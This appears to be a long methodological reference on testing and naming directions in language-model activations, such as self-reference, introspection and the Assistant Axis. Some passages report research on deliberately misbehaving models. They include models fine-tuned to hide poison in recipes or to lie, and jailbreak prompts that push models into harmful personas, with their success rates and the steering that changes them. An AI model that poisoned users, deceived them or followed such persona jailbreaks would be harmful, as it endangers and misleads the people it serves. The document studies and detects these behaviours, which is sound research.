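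The models were unusually easy cases. When Minder and colleagues mixed one part unrelated text with ten parts training data, the traces weakened considerably, and ordinary chat training left few or no readable traces. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) recovered more by comparing the two models' output scores instead of their activations. It found more relevant tokens at every mixture tested, including two parts unrelated text to one part fine-tuning data.

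Even these words can reflect surface features of the training text. Kocher and colleagues sorted the boosted tokens for one model into five groups. One group was about baking and another about code, but a third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the training documents.

A principal component would probably miss a trace of this kind. If a model leans towards cats in all contexts, that tendency is part of its average activation, which centring removes. A component's vocabulary therefore can't fully describe what the model contributes.

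### Positive controls

Failing to find a word after ablation is informative only if the method would have found the word had it been there. The researcher can check this by running the method on a positive control, a case where she knows the content is present.

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, give a good example. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B in several ways. One version learned to answer questions about numbers with former German city names, and went on to bring up German nationalism unprompted. Another learned to slip poisonous ingredients into fish recipes, and a third to tell obvious lies. For each version they calculated two differences at the last prompt token:

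neutral trace = average(fine-tuned, neutral prompts) − average(original, neutral prompts)

task trace = average(fine-tuned, training prompts) − average(original, training prompts)

They projected both traces onto the vocabulary and counted how many of the top 100 tokens were on a word list for the behaviour. At layer 32 of 40, the neutral trace of the German-cities model had 12 such tokens, including "Germany" and "Deutschland". The other two models had none.

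The fish-recipe model's task trace had 10 words about fish or poison, so the projection can detect such words at that layer. The zero in the same model's neutral trace therefore suggests that neutral prompts don't bring out the behaviour.

The count slightly overstates how specific the German result is. The word list includes "Hallo", "GmbH" (a type of company) and "Entwicklung" ("development"), which are evidence of the German language more than of cities or history. Kutsyk and Zieliński also added each neutral trace back to its model's activations and asked 12 questions about the model's behaviour. The German-cities model described its behaviour on three more questions than before, while the other two models did so on fewer. That agrees with the token counts, but 12 questions is a small test.

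Subtracting a neutral-prompt baseline can remove some of the content being studied. Kutsyk and Zieliński usually subtract the fine-tuned model's activations on neutral prompts from those on training prompts. For the German-cities model, this removed part of the content they were looking for. They solved the problem by taking the neutral baseline from the original model.

A positive control should use the same model, layer and type of projection as the test, because the choice of projection can decide the result. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), a model wrote about a ball game while avoiding the word "ball". At one middle layer, the Jacobian lens gave the unnamed sport a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens showed fragments of punctuation. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) lists BLOOM and OPT, two families of open models, as models on which the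 logit lens is known to fail.

PCA can fail as well, and ablation makes this more likely because it removes variance. If the noise is equal in every direction, PCA can find a direction in high-dimensional data only if the variance the direction adds exceeds roughly

σ²√(d/n)

where d is the width of the model and n the number of prompts. With σ = 1, a width of 1,600 and 200 prompts, the limit is about 2.8. In the constructed example, the distinction adds 10 before the ablation and only 1 afterwards. The researcher would find the original component easily and then miss v, even though the groups are still 2 apart along it. She would need more than 1,600 prompts to find it.

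This is only a rough guide because noise in real activations varies widely by direction. A direct check is to add a distinction of about the expected size, such as a mention of the weather in half of the ablated prompts, then refit and see whether a component captures it and has "weather" or "rain" among its top tokens. If this check fails, a missing "self" is very weak evidence.

### What the prompts alone would have told us

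Li and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, also compared two methods for describing activations in ordinary language against a language model given only the original text. On six kinds of factual question with Llama 3.1 8B, the text-only model and Latent Interpretation Tuning, which trains a model to read activations, both answered 64% correctly, while Patchscope answered 38% correctly. With Ministral 8B, the text-only model beat both methods.

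Equal scores mean we can't tell from these questions whether the trained reader did anything more than recover the text.

Li and colleagues therefore built a test with questions that could not be answered from the text. They fine-tuned a model on biographies of invented people, which included details such as favourite foods and sports, and confirmed that it had learned them. Both methods scored zero on all six attributes when used to read these facts from the model's activations. In a later experiment, they taught the facts to the describing model but not to the model whose activations it described, and the descriptions were right 12 to 50% of the time.

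W_U is only a matrix, so the list of top tokens can't be made up in this way. But the name a researcher gives those ten tokens can be, especially if she wrote the prompts. A text-only baseline is just as useful here. She can show the two groups of prompts, without any activations, to a colleague or a language model and ask which words best tell them apart. If the answer is "self", "itself" and "own", and those are also the component's top tokens, she could have chosen the name without running the model.

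## Self-reference as a test case

The name "self-reference" has at least five meanings. A direction with this name might respond to:

- first-person pronouns, such as "I" and "my"
- the word "self" and its relatives
- talk about AI
- an instruction to introspect
- processing that tracks the model's own state

Ordinary sentences often mix the features that a component might follow. "As an AI, I should examine myself" contains a pronoun, a "self" word, a mention of AI and something close to an instruction. If a researcher fits a component to sentences like this one, she can't tell from the separation which of these features the component follows.

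### Prompts that separate the meanings

The constructed prompts below separate each of the first four meanings from the next.

| What does the direction respond to? | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns (A) or the word "self" (B) | "I left my keys in my coat." | "The cat washed itself." |
| The word "self" (A) or talk about AI (B) | "The oven cleans itself." | "GPT-2 has 48 layers." |
| Talk about AI (A) or an instruction to introspect (B) | "Explain how GPT-2 reads a question." | "Observe what happens while reading this question." |

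If the direction responds to the word "self", the sentence about the oven should have a high value along it and the sentence about GPT-2 should have a low one. A single pair proves little, because ovens differ from language models in other ways. The researcher would need dozens of pairs with varied subjects.

Comparing prompts cannot show whether a direction responds to an instruction to introspect or tracks the model's own state. The model computes its state from the prompt, so any rewording that changes the state also changes the text. The researcher has to keep the prompt fixed and change the activations instead. For example, she could run "Observe what happens while reading this question" once normally and once with a "bread" vector added. If the direction responds only to the instruction, the activation along it should hardly change. A change would not show that the direction tracks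 the model's state, since adding a vector can shift later activations without the model representing that anything has happened.

Published work often defines "self-referential processing" by the instruction given to the model. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) induces it by telling a model to attend to the act of attending, or to "focus on focus". This definition makes it easy to tell when the condition is present, but it describes only the prompt, not what the model does in response.

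### Dadfar's introspection direction

Dadfar makes the stronger claim that what models write about themselves can track their internal states. The study begins with the "glint" direction described at the start of this reference. Dadfar chose the word because Claude, ChatGPT and Grok had each used it, rarely but consistently, when examining themselves in earlier experiments. Llama 3.1 8B then wrote ten texts examining itself and ten describing a lake at sunrise. Dadfar saved the last-layer activation wherever the model wrote "glint" and subtracted the average for the lake texts from the average for the self-examination texts.

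The result is a difference of averages, not a principal component. It has a definite sign, it can be found even when other sources account for more variance, and its name comes from the two contexts rather than from top tokens.

In this case PCA would have given almost the same result, as we can estimate from the published cosines. Scale every activation to length one, and assume equal numbers from each context. The squared distance between the averages is then about

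0.96 + 0.97 − 2 × 0.53 = 0.87

With two equal groups, the gap contributes a quarter of its square, or 0.22, to the total variance, and variation within the groups contributes about 0.035. The gap therefore accounts for about 86% of the variance, and the first component of these activations would lie very close to Dadfar's direction. With more varied prompts, that direction might rank much lower.

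The self-examination prompt not only has a different topic but also defines glints as "moments of recognition or activation" and asks for a step-by-step report. The direction could therefore reflect the figurative sense of "glint" or the format of the report.

A third context would help separate these explanations from introspection. For example, the model could describe a chess player's thinking step by step and report any glints of recognition. This keeps the figurative sense of "glint" and the format but removes the self-examination. If the activations at "glint" resembled those from the self-examination prompt, "introspection" would be the wrong name.

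The test on 40 new prompts described earlier (d = 4.27) contains a more direct sign that wording matters. Only one prompt fell where the two groups overlapped. It was about CPU architecture, and Dadfar attributes its high value to frequent use of the word "processing", which also appears in the self-examination prompt. We can't estimate from one prompt how much of the overall gap comes from vocabulary, but we would expect this kind of error if the direction were partly based on vocabulary.

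Dadfar also compared two versions of a longer prompt that tells the model to examine what happens when it processes the question "what are you?" The neutral version leaves open what the model might find, while the "deflationary" version adds that the model is statistical pattern-matching "with no interiority". The average value along the direction was 0.019 for the neutral version and 0.008 for the deflationary one. Dadfar takes this as evidence that the direction measures the degree of self-referential processing. However, both versions give the same basic instruction, so the gap might equally reflect their different vocabulary and tone.

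### Why the effect appears in a shallow layer

In a steering experiment, Dadfar added the direction at one layer at a time and reports that adding it at 6.25% of the model's depth most increased the density of introspective words in the output. This depth is layer 2 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 5 of 80 in the 70B version.

The figure therefore indicates where adding the vector has the greatest effect, which may not be where the model distinguishes self-examination from description. The direction comes from the last layer, and the same vector may mean something different in early layers. Early activations also tend to be shorter, so a vector of fixed length changes them proportionally more. This difference in length can't by itself explain why neighbouring layers responded so little, but scaling the vector to each layer's typical activation length would make the comparison more informative.

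The two Llama models could also match without sharing a mechanism. In a 32-layer model, neighbouring layers are about 3 percentage points of depth apart, so many different mechanisms could produce the same figure. In Qwen2.5-32B, the strongest layer was at 12.5% of depth. For the 8B Llama model, the paper gives the boost at layer 2 as about three times that of the next-best layer in one place and about one and a half times in another.

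The steered text suggests that the direction may have kept the special sense of "glint" that the extraction prompt supplied. Two published excerpts from steered runs of the 70B model include "Glint" as a name for a moment of processing, and "GLINT" was one of the closing words in steered 8B runs. The prompt for these runs didn't mention glints, so we would have little reason to expect the word if its contribution had cancelled completely when Dadfar subtracted the averages.

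### The words that models used about themselves

Dadfar's main argument rests on a different result, a link between the words a model uses and its activations. The prompt asks for 1,000 numbered "pulls", each an observation of the model's processing, and invites the model to invent words for what it finds. In 50 runs of Llama 3.1 70B without steering, the number of words such as "loop", "recursive" and "circular" correlated at 0.44 with autocorrelation, a measure of how closely the length of the activation at each token follows the length at the previous token. This measure doesn't compare the directions of the activations.

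None of the counted words appears in the prompt, which rules out direct copying. But the task in the prompt is to do the same thing a thousand times, and "loop" describes that well. Runs with more repetitive text could contain more such words and have steadier activations even if the model observes nothing about itself.

To check whether the numbered format alone produces introspective vocabulary, Dadfar asked for 1,500 pulls about a forest at dawn. Ten runs produced closing words such as "CANOPY" and "MOSS" and no introspective terms, so the format isn't enough. We would also expect this result if the vocabulary follows the topic in the prompt.

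Switching from the neutral to the deflationary prompt also changed the density of introspective words, by about twice as much as steering did (d of −1.17 against 0.59). Dadfar suggests that the prompt acts as a "permission gate" that controls how much self-referential content reaches the output. A simpler explanation is that models tend to write in the vocabulary of their instructions, and the study doesn't distinguish between the two.

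#### The descriptive control

The strongest evidence for Dadfar's interpretation is a control in which the model wrote about roller coasters, knitting and other subjects that involve loops. These 25 runs averaged 39 loop words each, compared with 4.4 during self-examination, but the correlation between the number of loop words and the autocorrelation of the activations was only 0.05. If writing "loop" always produced steadier activations, the correlation should have appeared in these runs too.

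The control works well for another word family. "Surge" and related words had a correlation of 0.44 with the largest activation during self-examination, and 0.60 in descriptions of ocean waves, financial markets and similar topics. Dadfar therefore classifies this link as a general effect of meaning rather than introspection.

For "loop", however, 25 runs are too few to establish a difference. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.05 runs from about −0.35 to 0.44, and a standard test comparing the two correlations gives p ≈ 0.10. Dadfar replies to concerns about sample size by noting that the control had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.53 or more. But the chance of detecting a correlation of 0.44 was only about 60%.

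The Qwen results are better on this point. During self-examination, "mirror" and related words correlated with slow oscillations in activation length at 0.62, compared with −0.09 in descriptions of lakes and glass (p ≈ 0.002 for the difference, by the same test). Self-examination is still not the only difference between the contexts, since one calls for a thousand short observations and the other for description.

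#### Length and multiple tests

Longer outputs contain more of every word, and their activations may also have different statistics. Dadfar doesn't adjust the word counts for length, arguing that deeper self-examination produces longer text, so the adjustment would remove part of the effect. Dadfar adds that the roller-coaster and other control runs were longer than the introspective ones and still showed no link. This reply is reasonable but depends on the same small control. Reporting the "loop" correlation with and without adjusting for length would be more direct.

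Dadfar also tested ten control words, including "the", "system" and "pull". "Pull" had a correlation of 0.40 with autocorrelation, close to the 0.44 for "loop". Dadfar set this result aside because the model numbers its pulls, so the word tracks the output by design. But "pull" comes from the prompt, so a prompt-driven word can track the activations nearly as well as one the model chose.

Dadfar corrected for nine tests, all of which remained significant, and says that earlier experiments on other models suggested the word categories before anyone collected activations. But Dadfar did not preregister them, and also describes links for "pulse", for "void", and between "resonance" and another measure. Those links failed later checks and aren't among the nine. Five word families and six activation measures make 30 possible pairs in Llama alone. Correcting for all 30 would leave "loop" borderline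 significant, while "mirror" in Qwen would easily remain significant.

Dadfar accepts that correspondence isn't self-knowledge, and that a process could produce accurate reports without anything like awareness or understanding. The paper also proposes a better test, checking whether autocorrelation is higher in the parts of a run where "loop" appears than in the rest of that run. This would remove the effect of differences between runs, such as their length. But if the model repeats whole phrases wherever it uses the word, the researcher would still have to separate repetition from self-observation.

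### Automatic labels on Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia's labels make the ambiguity easier to see, because several language models have often each labeled the same feature. The features come from sparse autoencoders and similar methods, which learn a large set of directions so that each activation is approximately a sum of a few of them. Unlike principal components, these directions needn't be at right angles, and each one is inactive on most tokens.

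Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash labeled one feature from layer 11 of Llama 3.1 8B "Self-reference". OpenAI's o4-mini describes the same feature as a detector of first- and second-person pronouns such as "you" and "my" (Neuronpedia lists both). The feature is active on about 0.1% of tokens. The sentence "Is this your umbrella?" would fit o4-mini's description, but a reader who saw only Gemini's label might expect the feature to respond when the model thinks about itself.

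The feature for words like "self" and "se stesso", mentioned earlier, is from layer 7 of the same model and has the same short label. So "self-reference" means pronouns in one case and forms of the word "self" in the other. A GPT-2 feature on Neuronpedia has three labels, each broader than the last. GPT-4 Turbo's label is for words with the prefix "self-", GPT-3.5 Turbo's is for mentions of self, and GPT-4o mini's is "self-reference and individualism". The first would include "self-service", which has nothing to do with individualism.

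We couldn't have recovered the pronoun feature's label from the vocabulary projection. The feature's highest-scoring tokens include "ruc", "oric", "configured" and "Gear", and the top ten scores fall only from 0.07 to 0.06. A random direction would look much the same, because among Llama's 128,256 tokens the tenth-highest score should be about 85% of the highest. The label may still be correct, since it comes from text on which the feature is active.

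A feature from the first layer of Gemma 2 2B is even harder to name from its top tokens alone. Its label is "self", but it lowers the score of " self" by 1.26, more than it lowers any other token's score. According to Neuronpedia, it also lowers the scores of "Self", the German "Selbst" and a Chinese word for "self". The tokens it raises include "myſelf", "Theſe" and "pleaſure", which are old spellings with a long s, and "Monfieur", probably a scanning error for "Monsieur".

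The feature may respond to the word "self" and make an immediate repetition less likely. If so, the label correctly describes the feature's input, while the projection describes its effect on the output. A researcher reading only the positive end might have named the feature "eighteenth-century printing". A principal component's input and its effect on the output can differ in the same way, so it helps to compare the tokens at each end with the prompts that have extreme values along the component.

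### Studies that hold the wording fixed

Searches in December 2026 found no published study that removes prompt content and refits a component labelled "self-reference". Two recent studies run a similar test, keeping the text the same and changing the chat format around it.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, presented the same text as a message from the model, the user or the system (the instructions that set up a conversation), changing only the markers for the sender's role. In 13 of 25 open-weight models, the activations for the model's own message were distinct from those for the other two versions. The researchers call this difference a "self-index".

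Seven models could recognise which messages were their own, and all seven had a self-index. If the two properties were unrelated, the probability of this would be 0.004. For example, when the researchers asked Qwen3.8-27B who wrote a message, the probability of the answer "you" was 0.77 if the message was marked as the model's own, and never above 0.07 if it was marked as someone else's. When the researchers replaced the values along eight directions per layer with those from the user's version, the rate of "you" fell to at most 0.07 in all seven setups they edited.

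The role markers are also part of the prompt, so this design doesn't remove every cue. But the user and system versions also have different markers, so they can serve as a comparison. In Qwen3.8-27B, the difference between the model's own message and the others kept 99% of its size from the first third of the message to the last, while the difference between the user and system versions kept only 50%. The wording of the markers alone wouldn't predict this gap.

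The self-index adds a sixth meaning to the list, marking a message as one's own. It doesn't require the model to have written the text, since the researchers supplied the messages, or any observation of the model's current processing. Li and colleagues built their directions from known differences between roles, so they didn't have to name an unlabelled component.

The other study, Maczan's *As a Language Model* (2026), compared answers to the same questions with and without the chat template, which adds the role markers. Across eight models, 53% of answers to self-related questions included a disclaimer such as "I'm just an AI" with the template, and 36% did without it. Claims of experience, such as "I feel", rose from 1% to 15% when the template was removed. A researcher who put questions about the model in chat format and questions about bicycles in plain text could therefore mistake an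 effect of the template for an effect of self-reference.

Disclaimers and claims of experience also have different directions. Maczan computed each as a difference of averages in three models, and the cosine between the two was only 0.17 to 0.44. Either direction could plausibly be named "self-reference". Maczan computed the disclaimer direction by comparing answers that contain phrases like "language model" with answers that don't, so some of its vocabulary may come from words the model has already written.

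### Evidence that models track their own states

None of these directions is sufficient for "self-reference" in its strongest sense. Much of the evidence for self-reference in that sense comes from experiments in which researchers add a concept vector to a model's activations and test whether the model can detect it. Lindsey found that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 could sometimes detect and identify the added concept, but described the ability as "highly unreliable" and dependent on context.

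*Can LLMs Introspect?* sets two conditions for introspection. The model must be unable to get the answer from the input, and it must represent its own representations, not just use them to do the task. The models tested couldn't reliably distinguish changes to their activations from changes to their input. The paper concludes that apparent successes may reflect a general ability to detect that something is unusual.

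*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026) reviews a year of such research, repeats existing experiments on a wide range of models and tests explanations that don't involve introspection. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can account for much of the apparent introspection. Definitive conclusions aren't possible yet, partly because outsiders can't examine the activations of the most promising models. Independent researchers can compute components and read their top tokens in open-weight models, and for these models Shiller finds that the other explanations generally weaken the case for introspection.

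## Testing whether the direction is real

A component can have a doubtful name and still be more than an accident of the prompts behind it. A researcher can test this before choosing a name. "Real" has several meanings here, and each needs its own test and control:

| What "real" means | Test | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The component returns on a fresh sample | Refit it on new prompts and take the cosine between the two fits | Cosines between random directions |
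| It separates new prompts | Measure prompts that played no part in the fit | Prompts from new templates, not just new prompts |
| The separation exceeds chance | Compare it with what the same procedure finds without a real distinction | Shuffled labels and random directions |
| The model's behaviour depends on it | Add the direction to the activations, or project it out | Random directions at the same strength |

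### Refitting on a fresh sample

The fresh sample should include new wording, because Noël found that new tasks in the same wording give almost the same direction. If two eigenvalues are nearly equal, the researcher should compare the plane containing both components, since the individual axes can rotate within that plane.

Two random directions in d dimensions have a typical cosine of 1/√d, or 0.025 for a model of width 1,600. But two fits of a real component can also fall well short of 1. Suppose the noise has the same variance in every direction and the distinction adds s times that variance. Then the cosine between two independent fits is roughly

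(1 − γ/s²) / (1 + γ/s), with γ = d/n

where n is the number of prompts in each fit. In the constructed example from earlier sections, s is 10. With a width of 1,600 and 200 prompts, γ is 8 and the expected cosine is only 0.51. With 2,000 prompts it is 0.92. A cosine of 0.51 would therefore be strong evidence that the component exists, but the researcher would know its direction only roughly, and its top tokens could easily change from one fit to the next. Noise in real activations is uneven, so these figures are only a guide.

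### Held-out prompts, shuffled labels and random directions

Activations have so many dimensions that even meaningless groups can look well separated. Suppose a researcher splits 200 prompts at random into two groups of 100 and subtracts one average from the other. With a width of 1,600 and a noise variance of 1 in every direction, the difference has a length of about

√(2 × 1,600/100) ≈ 5.7

The two groups therefore lie 5.7 standard deviations apart along this direction, but the expected gap on new prompts is zero. With the real groups of the constructed example, the same method would give a gap of about 8.5 standard deviations on the original prompts and 4.7 on new ones, so only the gap on new prompts is much evidence that the direction is real.

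PCA is less vulnerable because it doesn't use the labels. But a researcher who searches all 199 components for the one that best separates her groups is using the labels to choose it. Even with random labels, the best of the 199 would separate the groups by about 0.4 standard deviations.

To control for this, she can shuffle the labels many times and repeat the whole procedure each time, including the choice of component and layer. The probability that the true labels beat all of 99 shuffles by luck is 1 in 100. Prompts from the same template should share a label in each shuffle, or the control will treat them as independent.

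Comparing the direction with random ones tests whether it separates the groups unusually well. In the constructed example, the group averages are 6.32 apart, and a random direction would typically show a gap of 6.32/√1,600, or 0.16. That gap is too easy to exceed, so random mixtures of the centred activations are again a fairer comparison.

### Adding a direction and projecting it out

The tests so far only observe activations. To find out whether later layers use a direction v, the researcher has to intervene:

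adding: h → h + c·v

projecting out: h → h − (h·v)v

The number c sets how much of v to add. Adding v tests whether more of it produces a behaviour, and projecting it out tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Projecting out sets every activation's position along v to zero, which may be an unusual value, so setting it to the average of h·v is usually safer.

A direction can separate prompts without affecting the output. Tuomi used lists of nouns to build directions for edibility, "petness" and temperature, and found all three in the difference between "hot dog" and "cold dog". He then moved the "cold dog" activation towards "hot dog" along each direction and measured how far the prediction shifted on a scale from 0 (animal words) to 1 (food words). At layer 20 of Phi-2, moving along the temperature direction had no effect, although temperature made up a good part of the difference.

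Edibility alone shifted the prediction to 0.03 and petness alone to 0.01, but together they shifted it to 0.98. A researcher who tested only edibility would have concluded that the model hardly uses it. Finding no effect from one component is therefore weak evidence that the component doesn't matter.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues provide the most complete example of such tests on a principal component. They ran PCA on average activations for 275 characters in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The leading component had bards, ghosts and leviathans at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The researchers used these characters, not a vocabulary projection, to interpret the component. They proposed that it measures how far a persona is from the Assistant, the helpful character that chat models play by default.

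A cosine can't compare components from different models because each model has its own activation space. The researchers instead scored the same characters along each model's component and correlated the scores. For the leading component, the correlation was above 0.92 for every pair of models. In Qwen and Llama, the second component had "swarm" and "hive" at one end and "teenager" and "amateur" at the other. Its correlation was 0.89 between those two models but below 0.61 for pairs that included Gemma. The third components agreed even less.

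They also repeated the analysis on Gemma's base model, the version before training as an assistant. The first three components had cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with the originals. However, the base model processed the same responses, which the assistant version had generated, so the similarity could come from stylistic differences in the text, such as those between a bard's answers and a consultant's.

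A better test used the default Assistant, which was not among the 275 characters. On a scale from the lowest-scoring character to the highest, it was within 0.03 of one end of the leading component, but at least 0.27 from either end of each of the next nine. This supports the name as well as the direction, because the Assistant could have fallen in the middle. But in Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of one of the three models, the default Assistant was not at the end of the leading component.

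The "Assistant Axis" is a difference of averages, the default Assistant minus the characters, rather than the leading principal component. At the middle layer, its cosine with that component was above 0.71 in all three models. That is far above chance, but a cosine of 0.71 is an angle of about 45 degrees, so the two directions are related and not interchangeable.

#### What steering did

The researchers added the axis at every token in a middle layer while the models played characters close to the Assistant, such as a lawyer or a debugger. Steering away from the Assistant made all three models more likely to stop identifying as an AI. When asked its name in the role of a debugger, Qwen normally answered "Qwen", but when steered away from the Assistant, it answered that it was Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience.

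With stronger steering, the model called itself C-17 and spoke of praying to "the god of the code". Llama and Gemma also moved into mystical, poetic prose at high strengths. In its plain-language summary, Anthropic suggests that this style may be what different instances of role-playing share on average. Stronger steering therefore changed the kind of response the models gave, rather than only increasing one behaviour.

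Lu and colleagues also used 1,100 jailbreak prompts, which tell a model to play a character willing to help with something harmful. Without steering, these prompts succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. Steering towards the Assistant reduced harmful responses significantly, and steering away increased them slightly. Steering along the leading component had similar effects to steering along the axis.

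They then tried a gentler intervention, called activation capping, on Qwen and Llama:

h → h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0)

Capping raises an activation's position along a direction v to a threshold τ if it is below τ, and otherwise leaves the activation unchanged. Capping along the axis reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability. Capping along the leading component worked less well.

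The main gap is that the paper compares the axis with the leading component but apparently not with random directions. *Many Are My Names* (2026) includes such a control when it measures how learned features move a model along a similar axis. It subtracts the movement that comes only from a feature's overlap with the axis, then divides the rest by the spread among random features. It uses the axis only as a measuring scale, not as the unique direction of the Assistant persona.

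Lu and colleagues used a separate model to turn each user message into a vector, and these vectors accounted for 53% to 77% of the variance in where the next response fell along the axis. This matters for the name because a response's position on a real direction can depend heavily on what the user has just written.

### The same distinction with different tokens

Lu and colleagues compared models through characters. In the experiment mentioned at the start, Tuomi tested whether the top tokens would agree too, using five versions of Pythia-410M that differed only in their random starting weights. He compared pairs of prompts for sentiment, temperature, time and nationality, and projected each difference onto each network's vocabulary.

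The overlap of 0.08 between the top-ten lists is the number of shared tokens divided by the number of distinct tokens in the two lists, averaged over pairs of networks. Two lists that share one token would score 0.05, and lists that share two would score 0.11. For the sentiment contrast, the top tokens included "relaxation" in one network and "tails" in another. Nationality was more consistent, with "Alger" near the top in all five networks, along with "France", "Québec" or "Belgium".

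Tuomi also chose words to represent each concept and its opposite. In all 20 combinations of network and contrast, the difference raised the scores of the concept's words above those of the opposite's words. The distinction held across networks even though most of the top tokens changed.

This evidence has two weaknesses. Tuomi's directions are differences between single pairs of prompts, and principal components might behave differently. Also, in three of the four contrasts, the prompts end in different words, such as "hot" and "cold", and Tuomi read the activations at that last word. If his chosen words included these or closely related words, the consistent result could partly reflect the last word of the prompt. The sentiment contrast avoids this problem because both prompts end in "I".

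Even so, the experiment shows that a distinction can replicate in a second network with different top tokens, so a difference in tokens between networks is not evidence against a direction. The standard is stricter within one network because both fits use the same W_U. If their directions agree closely but their top tokens do not, the tokens are too unstable to support a name. Tuomi recommends confirming a distinction with words chosen in advance or by adding the direction to the activations.

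### The limits of steering

Many directions can produce the same change in behaviour. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) added a random perpendicular unit vector to each of its vectors for formality, politeness and sentiment. Across 100 new prompts, the effect on the output barely changed (an average Cohen's d of 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen). If the original vector also had length one, the combined vector was 45 degrees away from it. The Assistant Axis and the leading component are separated by roughly the same angle, so their similar steering effects are weak evidence that they represent the same thing.

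The random part may have had no effect, but in *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), quite different directions did work. The paper steered models with vectors for roles such as "skeptic", and some of these rivalled a vector built specifically to control sycophancy. The absolute cosine between each role vector and the sycophancy vector was below 0.17.

#### One vector, four tasks

One direction can also produce several unrelated effects. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. One of the tasks is writing with negative sentiment. He also trained two vectors that steer towards different tasks but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task.

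Both results contradict the common assumptions that a larger multiple of a vector means more of the same concept and that a sum of two vectors means both concepts together. If the first assumption fails, a steering result at one strength is weak evidence about the direction at other strengths.

Hewitt's experiments show that such directions exist, which is enough to undermine a test at a single strength. They don't show how often a principal component behaves like this, and he accepts that some directions may be truly linear. An obvious objection is that he trained his vectors to behave this way, whereas a principal component summarises activations the model produced by itself. He replies that averages of activations are also unnatural, and asks critics to define "natural" in a way that excludes his examples.

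#### States that no prompt produces

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves, under assumptions that fit common models, that adding a vector to one prompt's activation has zero probability of producing exactly the activation of another prompt. This holds even when the vector is a difference of averages. Prompts consist of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so one could in principle list them all, and the activations they produce are separate points in a continuous space. Someone could choose a vector to match another prompt's activation at one token, but the activations would almost surely differ at the next.

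The researchers also tested steering on three small models, using vectors for refusal and an "evil" persona. An algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations worked on ordinary activations but failed at the first token of steered ones. In another test, they put up to 64 examples of harmful answers before a harmful request. With enough examples, the Llama model often complied, as it did under steering. But its activations moved further from the steered ones, so similar behaviour can come from different internal states.

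The proof concerns exact matches, so it would apply equally to a shift of one part in a billion, which is too small to worry about. The practical question is how close steered activations come to natural ones, and Mishra and colleagues leave this to future work. But their result does show that even if steering along a component makes a model talk about itself, there may be no prompt that puts the model in the same state.

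### Making steering informative

Steering is still worth doing, because measurements of separation can't show whether later layers use a direction. The temperature direction in "hot dog" seemed to be a meaningful part of the difference until Tuomi added it and saw no effect. The problems above are mainly reasons to test more steering strengths and use better controls.

A dose curve records the behaviour at many values of c, both positive and negative. The spread of the activations gives a sensible scale for c. In the constructed example, the groups have averages of −3.16 and +3.16 along the component, so c = 6.32 moves the lower average onto the higher one. A behaviour that changes steadily within that range and reverses when c changes sign is much better evidence than a large effect at c = 30, where the activations are far outside their usual range.

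Some of Tuomi's other experiments also scale a direction relative to its natural size. He computed the difference between literal and metaphorical uses of "cold" and added it to a prompt about a chilly reception at a party. At 0.65 times its natural size, the difference changed the model's top prediction from "chilly" to "below", as in "below freezing". The equivalent direction for "heavy" did not restore the literal meaning even at twice its natural size.

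Random directions should have the same length as the tested direction and be tested at the same strengths. The original analysis in *Playing Devil's Advocate* compared roles at a particular strength with random directions averaged over all nonzero strengths, so the strengths didn't match. One random direction isn't enough. *Angular Steering* (2025), which rotates activations within a plane, tried random planes in six models. Five showed little or no effect, while Qwen2.5-3B changed erratically. With 99 random directions, the researcher can see how unusual her component's effect is.

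She should also measure behaviours that she doesn't expect to change. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that increasing the strength of a "nervous" vector from 0 to 2 raised a model's nervousness score by 83.8 points and its carelessness score by 15.4. The effect was mostly specific, but a researcher who scored only carelessness might have named the vector differently. Steering can also damage the model's general performance. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* recommends checking for this with short versions of standard benchmarks and perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts good text.

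When a direction supposedly concerns the model itself, it matters which behaviour the researcher tests. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, applied the same steering while models answered questionnaires about risk and while they performed risky tasks. The directions that changed the answers were largely separate from those that changed the actions. If a component changes only what a model writes about itself, the researcher has shown an effect on the self-description but not on anything it describes.

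Even a component that passes every test in this section can have the wrong name. The component in the constructed example mostly reflects wording, with a smaller part that reflects processing. With enough prompts, it would reappear in a fresh sample, separate new prompts of the same two kinds and easily outperform shuffled labels. Adding it would move the activations three times as far along the wording direction as along the processing direction, so either part could be responsible if the model began to write about itself. Projecting it out would remove both parts of the difference between the groups. The tests would support the claim that the direction is real, but they wouldn't settle whether to call it "reflexive wording" or "self-reference".

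## Testing the name of a real direction

Even when a direction is well established, several names usually fit the evidence for it. Most of them will also fit any further prompts of the kind that suggested them, so collecting more of those prompts doesn't help the researcher choose. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that researchers should test interpretability findings against explicit alternative hypotheses, which for a name are the other names that could fit.

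### Comparing rival names

The researcher should write down several possible names for the direction before she runs any new prompts. She can draw some from the token lists and others from the topic, wording and format of the original prompts. She then looks for new prompts that should have a high value along the direction if one name is right and a low value if another is.

In a constructed example, the original prompts are customer emails. Half complain about faulty goods and ask for money back, and the other half are thank-you notes. The first component separates the two groups, and the top tokens at the complaint end include "sorry", "refund" and "unacceptable". The table shows the scores that four possible names imply for new prompts (1 for high, 0 for low). The measured values are scaled so that the thank-you notes average 0 and the original complaints average 1.

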